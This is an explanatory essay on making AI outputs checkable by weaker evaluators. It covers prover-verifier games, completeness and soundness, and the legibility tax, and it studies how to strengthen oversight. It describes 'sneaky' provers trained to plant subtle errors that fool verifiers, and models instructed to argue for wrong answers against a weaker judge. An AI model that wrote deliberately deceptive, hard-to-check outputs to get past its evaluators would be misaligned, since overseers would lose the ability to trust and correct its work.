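# Requiring AI Outputs That People Can Check, and What It Costs

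## Outputs nobody can judge and the rule that only checkable ones count

AI systems now write software, mathematical proofs, business plans and medical opinions, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on them. The decision is manageable when checking an output takes much less skill than producing it. A person who could never solve a maze can still follow a marked path and see that it reaches the exit. The decision becomes hard when an output is too long to read or too strange to follow, or when its effects are too far off to foresee. One response is to accept only outputs that somebody can check, and to train or restrict AI systems to produce them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions a weaker model could check. They compare such a rule to the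 requirement that courts support their rulings with written opinions.

The need for a response of this kind grows as AI systems improve. According to *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published online by the research organisation FAR.AI, the tasks AI can do keep getting harder, but the tasks humans can reliably evaluate do not.

An aligned AI system is one that does what people want of it. By one simple definition, a system is aligned if an evaluator would approve its outputs. The evaluator is the person, group or program that decides whether an output is acceptable, using stated tools and a stated amount of time. This criterion is behavioral because it depends only on outputs, not on what the system is trying to do. Researchers also use "alignment" for other ideals, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a position paper, argues that work towards one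 can set back another.

Suppose a network administrator asks an AI system for a new firewall configuration, the list of rules that determines which traffic may enter a company's network. The system returns 3,000 rules, and the administrator has one afternoon to review them. The output could be configuration A, which would keep out every attack the company is likely to face. It could also be configuration B, which differs from A in two rules, more than a thousand lines apart, that together let in traffic from one hostile address. Both look plausible, and the administrator can't tell whether either is acceptable. The approval criterion therefore yields no result for either configuration, although it should separate A from B.

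So approval has three values: yes, no and undefined. Write e(x, z) for the evaluator's verdict on output z for task x. The acceptance rule is then:

- accept z if e(x, z) = yes;
- reject z if e(x, z) = no or e(x, z) = undefined.

A verdict of "undefined" means that the evaluator can't judge the output. Configuration A is secure whether or not the administrator can tell, so rejecting it implies nothing about its quality. An organisation can instead count "undefined" as "yes", which is roughly what happens when people install software that nobody on the staff has read. It can also require evaluators to guess. In the OpenAI experiment, human judges had 45 seconds per solution and two buttons, True and False, with instructions to make their best guess if time ran out.

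Training adjusts a system towards whatever earns approval. If an undefined verdict counts as a yes, a flaw too obscure to find carries no penalty, and a wide enough search over possible outputs will turn up configurations like B as readily as configurations like A, even without any ill will. The acceptance rule protects against this by withholding approval from outputs nobody can judge.

The rule excludes configuration A, along with every other good output that the evaluator cannot recognise as good. Approving the new firewall because its logs show no attacks after a year would bring back the situation that the rule was meant to exclude. The logs could be quiet because the network is secure or because the configuration happens to silence the alarms, and an administrator who could not read the firewall's rules cannot tell which. But refusing all evidence of this kind would also exclude a great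 deal of sound human judgment, which rests only on similar things having worked before.

Nobody foresees all the consequences of any action, so an evaluator who insisted on complete understanding would answer "undefined" to everything. To be usable, the rule needs a specific question, such as whether the configuration admits traffic from any address outside an approved list, and a tolerable error rate. The rule then offers protection only on that question.

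### Correct, checkable, legible, explained

An output is *correct* if it is right, whoever looks at it. It is *checkable* if a named evaluator can reliably tell whether it is correct, so a wrong answer can be checkable too. It is *legible* if a person can follow it and check it by reading. It is *explained* if it comes with an account of how the system arrived at it. Most of these properties can occur without the others, though people often use the words interchangeably.

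An output that identifies a face can be correct and have none of the other properties. Kirchner and colleagues note that people recognise faces easily but struggle to explain in words why a face belongs to a particular person. If a system correctly names the person in a photograph and adds nothing else, an evaluator who has never met that person and has no other picture of them cannot check the answer.

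Suppose a system falsely states that two 300-digit numbers multiply to give a certain 600-digit number. This output is checkable, because a computer can find the error at once. But no reader would spot the error by eye, and nothing in the output shows where the two numbers came from.

A legible output is always checkable, because legibility is one way of being checkable. But it may be incorrect, and it may not show how the system reached its answer. For example, the line "17 × 24 = 340 + 78 = 418" is legible because a reader can see that 17 × 4 is 68, not 78, so the total should be 408. The line is wrong, and the system may have reached 418 by a different route and written the sum afterwards.

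A complete record of the arithmetic inside a neural network might accurately explain how it reached a mistaken diagnosis. But the record would run to billions of operations, and a doctor could not tell from it whether the patient has the disease. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explainability, which concerns how a model reasoned, rightly or wrongly, from legibility, which lets somebody verify the answer and ignore the reasoning behind it. They add that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That ranking seems right for a proof or a bridge design, but less obviously right for a decision that the person affected may want to contest.

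### Completeness and soundness

An evaluator can fail by turning away good work or by letting bad work through. Two conditions, completeness and soundness, rule out these failures, and they have a standard mathematical form. Let c(x, z) equal 1 if solution z to problem x is correct and 0 if it is not. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. The prover π, the model that produces solutions, answers problem x with π(x). In the version that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) adopts, the conditions are:

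- **Completeness:** for every x, if c(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every possible solution z′, if c(x, z′) = 0, then v(x, z′) = 0.

A verifier is complete if it accepts the prover's correct solutions, and sound if it rejects every incorrect solution that anyone could submit, including those designed to look right. Completeness depends only on what this particular prover writes, so a complete verifier may still reject a correct but chaotic solution, as long as the prover never writes that way.

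Kirchner and colleagues had defined both conditions differently. Their completeness condition is c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every x, so the prover must solve every problem and also convince the verifier. The 2026 paper calls this unnatural, because a model can fail on some problems and still give correct, checkable proofs on others. This is a good objection, because how often a system is right and how well somebody can tell are separate quantities, and a definition that merges them makes it hard to see which has changed. The earlier definition of soundness is more lenient, since it considers only wrong solutions from provers of the same model family. This restriction is practical, because a verifier has to withstand the kind of model whose answers people intend to use.

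People and neural networks satisfy neither condition perfectly, so in practice we measure each as a rate. As an example with invented numbers, suppose different evaluators apply the acceptance rule to 200 solutions to mathematics problems, 100 correct and 100 incorrect.

| Evaluator | Verdicts on 100 correct (yes / no / undefined) | Verdicts on 100 incorrect (yes / no / undefined) | Accepted | Of these, incorrect |
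|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ten minutes each | 90 / 2 / 8 | 3 / 87 / 10 | 93 | 3 |
| Teacher, 45 seconds each | 40 / 4 / 56 | 8 / 30 / 62 | 48 | 8 |
| Proof-checking program | 20 / 0 / 80 | 0 / 15 / 85 | 20 | 0 |
| Teacher, 45 seconds each, errors designed to deceive | 40 / 4 / 56 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 85 | 45 |

With ten minutes per solution, the teacher accepts 90% of the correct solutions and rejects 97% of the incorrect ones. With only 45 seconds, the teacher accepts 40% of the correct solutions and rejects 92% of the incorrect ones. The time limit mainly affects correct solutions because the rule rejects any solution for which the teacher's verdict is undefined, and many are. If the teacher had to guess in those cases and tossed a coin each time, 28 more correct solutions and 31 more incorrect ones would be accepted. Incorrect solutions would then make up 39 of 107 acceptances, over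 a third, compared with a sixth under the rule.

The proof-checking program makes no mistakes, but it can check only solutions written in its own formal language, and just 20 of the 100 correct solutions are. If somebody translated the other 80, the same program would accept all 100. Changing the outputs alone can therefore improve completeness.

In the last row, the same teacher faces errors from someone who knows which steps a hurried reader skips. More than half of the accepted solutions are now wrong, and the acceptance rule helps little because the teacher is confident and mistaken about those 45. Treating "undefined" as "no" protects only against ignorance that the evaluator notices. Protection against unnoticed ignorance requires soundness, and a test on ordinary mistakes can make an evaluator look far sounder than it is.

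### Where the ideas come from

Completeness and soundness come from theoretical computer science. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) wrote that a procedure for proving theorems should make it possible to prove a true theorem (completeness) and impossible to prove a false one (soundness). Checking a proof should also be easy, however long it took to find. Their prover has unlimited computing power, while their verifier has little and need not trust the prover. They wanted to extend the existing theory, which covered proofs that can be "written down in a book", to proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners interrupt with questions. László Babai independently devised a similar scheme, the Arthur-Merlin game, in which the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses.

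One of their examples shows how a weak verifier can hold a strong prover to the truth. Some numbers are squares modulo m, meaning that they are the remainder when m divides some square number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is a square because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 2, while 3 is not a square. For a large m with unknown factors, nobody knew an efficient way to decide such questions. Say the prover claims that y is not a square modulo m. The exchange goes as follows:

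1. The verifier picks a random number r and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of r², on tails the remainder of y × r².
2. The prover must name the result of the toss.
3. They repeat this with fresh numbers and fresh tosses.

If the claim is true, heads always yields a square and tails never does, so the all-powerful prover can identify every toss correctly. If the claim is false, both results are random squares and the prover can only guess. A false claim passes 20 tosses with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

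A verifier who follows these steps becomes convinced but learns nothing else, because the prover only repeats coin tosses the verifier already knew. A verifier who cheats could learn more by sending a number of its own choosing and finding out whether it is a square, so the three computer scientists built a more elaborate protocol to prevent this. In such protocols, called zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier learns nothing except that the assertion is true (Vadhan 2007, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*). These proofs explain about as little as an output can while remaining checkable.

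The journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) also describes something close to the undefined verdict. A judge receives a sample from one of two sources and must say which source it came from. The verdict becomes "meaningless" when it has essentially no correlation with the true source, which depends on the size of the sample and how much time the judge has. Much like the administrator with one afternoon, a judge limited to a feasible amount of time can be unable to distinguish two sources that would be easy to tell apart with unlimited time.

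In the mid-2010s, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about a version of this problem in supervising AI. His essay *Abstract approval-direction*, on the website Arbital, considers an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider good upon reflection. To guide such an agent, the operator needs to know everything the AI system knows, "and nothing more". If the agent must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the operator only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence and thinking time.

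This is hard because a trained system has learned patterns from more data than any overseer can review, and the overseer has to recover whatever part of that knowledge is relevant to the action being judged. Christiano called this problem informed oversight. The firewall that silences its own alarms is a variant of one of his examples.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates the downsides of aligning a model into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. The performance tax is the drop in a model's score on some capability after alignment. Kirchner and colleagues cite the essay when they use the phrase "legibility tax", which does not appear in it, for the gap in accuracy they found between a model trained only to be correct and one trained to be checkable as well.

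## Training a model to write solutions a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues used school arithmetic in the experiment behind the term "legibility tax", and they also tested whether solutions written for a weak model were easier for people to check. They adapted their method from a game that Anil, Zhang and colleagues had introduced three years earlier in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and had tried only on toy problems.

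### Why the verifier has to move first

In the 2021 game, two neural networks, a verifier and a more powerful prover, work on a yes-or-no question. The verifier scores by answering correctly, and the prover scores whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. Good evidence helps both of them when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can score only by deceiving the verifier. A verifier therefore does well if it accepts only messages from the prover that it can check.

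Training does not always produce such a verifier. The outcome depends heavily on which player commits to a strategy first, where a strategy is a complete rule for what to send, or what to accept, on every question. Suppose the prover commits first, and half of all questions have the answer yes. The prover's penalty on each question is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Any difference between the prover's messages in yes cases and in no cases lets the verifier lower p in the no cases. Because the penalty rises steeply as p approaches 0, this adds more to the prover's penalty in the no cases than it removes in the yes cases. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information. The verifier then guesses p = 1/2 every time, and the prover's penalty is only about 0.69 per question. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone",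 after the propaganda tactic of drowning facts in noise.

The incentives change if the verifier commits to a rule before the prover chooses its messages. Suppose the verifier answers "yes" only when the message points to evidence it can inspect. The prover then does best by sending evidence when it exists, and no message will help when it doesn't. A verifier with a rule that can be fooled can always improve by switching to a complete and sound one, because the prover will adapt and supply proofs.

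Game theorists call the stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower gives its best reply to the leader's strategy, and the leader, knowing how the follower will respond, cannot do better with another strategy. Anil and colleagues prove that reaching this equilibrium with the verifier as leader is necessary and sufficient for complete and sound checking. The verifier must choose its rule before seeing the question, since otherwise it could adopt the rule "always give the right answer to this question" and ignore the prover. If both players choose at the same time, sound checking is still an equilibrium, but so is a deadlock in which the verifier ignores every message and the prover has no reason to send useful ones.

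In one of their toy tests, the task was to decide whether an image made of 10 × 10 red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover's message to know where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if there was one and otherwise the location of the most plus-like patch, which the verifier rejected. The researchers then froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still right. They also trained a verifier alongside a prover that always cooperated, and under the same attacks it accepted every false claim, because it had never received misleading messages in training and so had not learned to check them against the image.

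### Correct solutions that people could not judge

Kirchner and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with arithmetic word problems and the prover's message with a worked solution. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age, which is 45. The team took the problems from a standard grade-school collection and added 100,000 generated by ChatGPT.

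They began with a baseline that used reinforcement learning without a verifier. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn reward more likely. Here the reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the known one, which a program checked. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. At around 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the length limit and accuracy dropped sharply.

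The team then gave solutions to human contractors under the 45-second limit, with no scratch paper or calculator. Half the solutions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model wrote them. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from the same model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of training for correctness. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors.

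Contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve. This is where their accuracy matters most, because a model that is right half the time is useful only to people who can tell which of its answers are correct. Less checking is needed on types of problems that the model nearly always gets right.

This could happen without the model hiding anything. Text that helps a model reach an answer may not help a reader confirm it, and the reward did not depend on whether the text helped the reader.

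### One round of training

The researchers added a verifier so that training would take checkability into account. Both models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's pretraining (its initial training) used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The researchers trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half.

A single prover model plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it has to solve the problem and explain every step. In the sneaky role the instructions announce a "dishonest mode" and ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. A round then goes as follows:

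1. A fresh copy of the small model trains as the verifier, on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the large model trains as the prover against this verifier, with a role drawn at random for each problem. Helpful solutions earn reward for being correct and convincing, sneaky ones for being incorrect and convincing.
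3. The round stops when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high with the verifier as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. Solutions from the new prover join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The verifier gives each solution z to problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any number. It learns by comparing a correct solution z₁ with an incorrect solution z₂. Its estimated probability that z₁ is the correct one is σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.88 if z₁ scores 2 points higher. Training raises this probability, with a small penalty that keeps scores near 0.

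Both models start afresh in every round, so any improvement between rounds must come through the verifier's data. If the sneaky prover finds a trick that works in round 1, solutions using that trick become labelled examples of errors in round 2, and the prover has to find another. According to OpenAI, training as a whole ends once the sneaky prover can no longer write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Some runs used a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps per round instead of the stopping rule in the list, but the team saw no qualitative difference between these and the runs that stopped early.

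### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove a result like that of Anil and colleagues for their two-role game. Here c(x, z) and v(x, z) have their earlier meanings, so scores run from 0 to 1 again. Write r(v, q) for the prover's reward, where q is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it does not. The theorem needs two conditions on the reward:

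- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not;
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

The verifier minimises a loss over an equal mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions, and this loss is zero only if every score equals c(x, z).

By Theorem 1, if the prover can adopt any rule that assigns one solution to each problem, then a verifier and a helpful prover belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader if and only if they are complete and sound. "Complete" has its stricter meaning here, which also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem.

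One direction of the proof is short. If the pair is complete and sound, each helpful solution is correct and scores 1, so it earns r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover does best with a wrong solution, which a sound verifier scores 0 and which therefore earns r(0, 1). A correct solution would not fit the sneaky role and would earn less. The verifier makes no errors, so its loss is already zero, and no player can gain by changing strategy.

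For the other direction, start from an equilibrium. The verifier could have chosen a perfect rule, so its loss must be zero. There are three ways in which completeness or soundness could still fail:

- The helpful prover gets some problem wrong. Then it could switch to a correct solution and earn more.
- The helpful prover gets a problem right, but the solution scores below 1. Then the verifier's loss is above zero.
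- Some wrong solution, which perhaps nobody has submitted, would score above 0. Then the sneaky prover could submit it and earn more than it does now, because a verifier with zero loss gives the sneaky prover's current solution a score of 0 if it is wrong, and if it is correct it does not fit the role.

Each case contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium. The third case shows why the sneaky prover is needed. Zero loss means only that the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives. Because the sneaky prover would find and submit any wrong solution with a positive score, this result extends to every solution anyone could write.

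Most of the proof's assumptions don't hold for real language models. These models pick words partly at random and can't carry out every possible rule, and training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. The proof also relies on a verifier that can reach zero loss, which would be difficult for a model with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also found that the older equilibrium result of Anil and colleagues holds only under tight restrictions on both players' strategies. Without those restrictions, some problems have a valid protocol, but reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. Their counterexample concerns the yes-or-no game, so it does not refute Theorem 1, but it is a warning that these guarantees depend heavily on details that no training run satisfies.

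### A reward that penalises some correct solutions

The reward that worked best in practice also breaks the theorem's first condition. Kirchner and colleagues call it signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role, and the program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score. Call the result the centered score, V′. In the helpful role, the reward is:

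- V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution is correct;
- −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution is incorrect;
- −1 if V′ ≤ 0, whether or not the solution is correct.

In the sneaky role, the first two cases swap signs. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with centered scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, and the first and third are correct.

| Solution | Correct? | Centered score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward for correctness alone |
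|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | No | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Solution 3 is correct, but the verifier rated it only as convincing as the average solution, so it gets the same low reward as the two wrong ones. Training will make solutions like it rarer. If the prover has a reliable method that the verifier can't follow well and a simpler method that sometimes fails, this reward can favour the simpler method and reduce accuracy. A wrong solution can even get a higher reward than a right one. For example, a wrong solution with a centered score of 0.3 gets −0.3, while a right one with a centered score of −0.1 gets −1.

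The researchers used this reward because training went worse with one much closer to the theorem. In that alternative, a solution that fits its role earns its verifier score and any other solution earns −2. Solution 3 would then have earned its own score, well above the penalty for a wrong answer. If verifiers are getting harder to fool, the sneaky prover should need more steps to fool them each round, but with the alternative reward the number of steps did not rise consistently.

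The likely cause was style. If helpful and sneaky solutions look different on the surface, a verifier can do well in training by recognising which role wrote a solution, without checking any arithmetic. To test this, the team trained a very small model to guess the role behind each solution. Under the reward closer to the theorem, the small model could guess the role easily throughout training. Under signed relative convincingness, it could do so easily by the end of the first round, but its guesses were close to chance in the last. Putting convincingness ahead of correctness seems to have kept the two roles similar enough for the verifier to learn something about mathematics. The theorem that motivated the experiment therefore does not explain why it worked.

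Besides the reward, two other features of the training may have reduced accuracy. Both roles shared one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, perhaps because the same model was learning to be wrong in its other role. The solution also had to serve as both the model's working and its proof to the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this made their estimate of the tax too pessimistic, and suggested having a separate translator model write the proof.

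### What the training achieved

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, against 80% for the model trained only to be correct. OpenAI says the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the model trained only to be correct, which would put the starting model at around 40%.

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly with each round. By the end they did as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, but no better. Checkability training made the model considerably more accurate without the loss of legibility that ordinary training had caused.

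The training reward used a small language model's assessments of the solutions but no human judgments of legibility. The researchers were surprised that the improvement in legibility carried over to people. If that transfer holds more widely, it is the paper's most useful finding, because small models are cheap to run and can check millions of solutions.

The verifiers also generally became harder to fool in later rounds. The team tested this by training new sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round, using three different rewards, and counting the steps until an attack succeeded. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the initial round. At a thousandth, two of the three attacks still worked on verifiers from rounds before the fourth. These tests measure how much effort an attack takes, so an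 attacker with a larger budget might still succeed.

Meanwhile, the errors that got through became subtler, as OpenAI's examples on the problem about Shawna show. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that five times 9 is 36, an error anyone who knows the multiplication table can catch. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

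GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions fit this pattern. Over the rounds, the average portion became more valid but the worst portion in each solution stayed very poor, so a sneaky solution from a late round was mostly sound with one bad step.

Training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. With 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the prover's solutions became less accurate and less legible. One model trained this way wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and repeated the statement many times with slight rewording. It then switched from years to dollars and gave 385 as the answer to the problem about Shawna's father. Presumably the verifier was too weak to distinguish a solution from a string of phrases that often occur in solutions.

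A verifier the same size as the prover failed differently. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself. They could not rule out that better training settings would have made both sizes work. But if verifiers do work only within a certain size range relative to the prover, one chosen for today's prover would eventually be too small for its successors. It is also unclear where a person would fall on a scale of pretraining compute.

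### How far the evidence reaches

Every step of the training relies on known answers, because both the verifier and the prover's reward require labels marking which solutions are correct. But the acceptance rule is meant for cases where nobody can tell whether an output is right. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be checkable on problems with known answers would stay checkable on problems without them. They did not test this, and could hardly have done so with only one dataset.

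The dataset was also easy, and its solutions follow a standard pattern. Any patient adult could have checked one in five minutes. The 45-second limit made checking artificially hard, to simulate solutions that an expert could not check even in a week. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a hurried reader mostly needs a short, orderly solution, while an expert facing an unfamiliar proof may lack the concepts to follow it at any speed. Training that helps the hurried reader may not help the expert at all.

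The main human study was otherwise careful. It gathered 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, randomised what each person saw, capped each person's work at four hours, and excluded four people whose answers were no better than chance. It also left out problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong in 128 attempts, which were about a third of the problems in each round. The results therefore cover problems of medium difficulty with an even split of right and wrong solutions, and they don't measure how many bad solutions a user would accept in ordinary use.

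One of the paper's main claims, that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training progressed, rests on weaker evidence. The result in the abstract comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice would have hidden some of the decline, and fatigue could have caused all of it. The human results therefore add little to the examples and GPT-4's ratings, which make it believable that the solutions became subtler.

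The same pilot supplied the human data for two other findings. First, people find it hard to judge solutions written for an equal-sized verifier. Second, a simpler scheme made verifiers more robust in some respects but did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy. In that scheme there are no roles, the prover is rewarded only with the verifier's score, and each round runs until accuracy falls below 20%. If a proper study confirmed the second finding, it would mean that a verifier can become harder to fool without the solutions becoming more legible to people.

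The 20-point gap in accuracy also depends on which two models one compares. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read, and the gap would have been smaller. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### Later tests and extensions

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* contains the closest thing to a replication of Kirchner and colleagues' method, which it uses as a baseline for a new one. The prover was Meta's small open model Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 test problems of the same grade-school type, the prover got 9.6% right before this training, 57.0% after training only for correctness, and 22.3% after training in the prover-verifier game.

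The tax reappeared and was larger, as the game delivered about a quarter of the available improvement in accuracy, compared with half at OpenAI. As in the original experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy began to decline after a certain number of steps. But this version differed in several ways that could affect accuracy. The sneaky prover received the correct answer in advance, the training algorithm and the verifier's loss were different, and the verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, probably a much narrower gap than OpenAI's. Training ended in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. The replication included no human tests, so it confirms that the method limits gains in accuracy but doesn't show whether it helps people check solutions.

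In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) asked whether accurate models are harder to follow in general. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed the opening part of each to a much weaker model, let it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer openings. Legibility is the weak model's average accuracy across these openings.

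More accurate models tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). The most accurate of the 12, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had the eleventh-highest score. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third in accuracy, scored highest, so high accuracy evidently does not rule out reasoning that a weaker model can use. The score covers only problems that all the large models solved, so it measures how well good reasoning helps a weaker model, but not whether that model would notice bad reasoning. In a separate analysis, Roytburg and colleagues found that the score helped predict how well weak models could verify mathematical and logical reasoning, though less so for reasoning that depends on facts.

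Other work lets the verifier ask questions, as in the interactive proofs of the 1980s. In OpenAI's experiment, the verifier read one solution and gave it one score. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a single message limits what a verifier can check even in theory, and that several rounds would let it check a much wider class of problems. They designed multi-round games and tried them on a task in which a weaker language model decides whether code meets its specification.

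Some recent systems use instructions instead of training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instructs the prover to break its reasoning on a science question into small claims that can each be checked independently, and to justify in more depth only the claim that the verifier challenges. This is easy to set up because it works with existing models. But instructions alone don't train the prover to find errors the verifier misses, so it is harder to know how sound the verifier is.

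*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) directly tests such a verifier on 198 difficult science questions. The prover, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the right answer and instructions to defend a wrong one over up to 12 rounds of discussion. The verifier, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, had no warning that the prover might deceive it. It accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases (6.1%). When the prover had instructions to deceive strategically, the number rose to 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

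These rates are low, but they cover only two styles of deception, and the paper does not present them as an upper limit for other provers. OpenAI's sneaky provers became dangerous through thousands of training steps against a particular verifier, with a reward for every success, while Sonnet had no such training against Haiku.

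## Using a second model to make finished answers checkable

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested having a separate translator model write the proof. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST, a university in South Korea, try this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train one model, the solver, solely to produce correct answers. Then they freeze its weights and train a second model, the translator, to rewrite each finished solution so that a weaker verifier can check it.

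### What the translator learns to do

A translation is *faithful* if its final answer matches the solver's. Like the prover in the original game, the translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it receives the problem and the solver's solution, and its reward rises with the verifier's score as long as the translation keeps the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and is rewarded for a convincing solution that ends in a wrong one. Without the correct answer, it would have to solve each problem to make sure its own answer was wrong. As before, the verifier trains on both kinds of output.

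This design needs the looser definition of completeness because the translator keeps the solver's answers, so it can't get every problem right unless the solver does. When the solver is wrong, the verifier should reject the answer however the translator words it.

Their theorem extends the earlier result to the new game. With the verifier as leader, a verifier and a translator belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if the translator is faithful on every problem and the verifier is complete and sound. The new part of the proof concerns faithfulness. In the theorem's version of the reward, any translation that keeps the solver's answer gets a higher reward than any that changes it, so an unfaithful translator could always increase its reward by keeping the answer.

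The theorem does not guarantee that the intermediate steps are right, because it counts a solution as correct if the final answer is right. A verifier that already has every answer and checks only the last line would be complete and sound, and a translator could satisfy it by submitting the answer without a proof. This would still be an equilibrium, since the theorem does not limit what the verifier can work out alone. The game produces real proofs only if the verifier is too weak to judge answers without them.

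The verifier in the experiment was probably not that weak. Kim and Lee used the same models as in their replication of the ordinary game, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and the smaller but newer Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2-1.5B a score of 58.5%, though the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same model at 46.9%. The solver reached 57.0% after training, on a different test set of similar problems. The comparison is rough because the verifier has to score a solution without writing out its own working, but it may have been about as good at these problems as the model it was checking. Kim and Lee do not report testing the verifier with only the problem and the final answer, which would have shown how much it relied on the proof.

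One of their sample problems adds to the doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver's own solution ends with the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version is much shorter. It works out that 126 books were lent today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The two versions differ mainly in their last lines, so a verifier can tell which is right only by doing the addition itself. This is a single example, and a person could easily fill in the missing step. Still, the translator was instructed to explain every step, and training led it to drop the one needed to check the answer.

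### One right answer lost

Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems for training, half for the solver and translator and half for the verifier, and another 1,024 for testing. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% | 98 | 926 |
| Solver | 57.0% | 584 | 440 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% | 583 | 441 |
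| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% | 228 | 796 |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the problems (1,022), and the system got one fewer right than the solver alone, so the legibility tax almost disappeared when measured by accuracy.

The translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer, so its high accuracy mostly shows that it can copy a number. If making answers checkable still loses some correct answers, the loss will appear in the verifier's decisions, because the acceptance rule treats a correct answer that the verifier rejects the same as one the solver never found.

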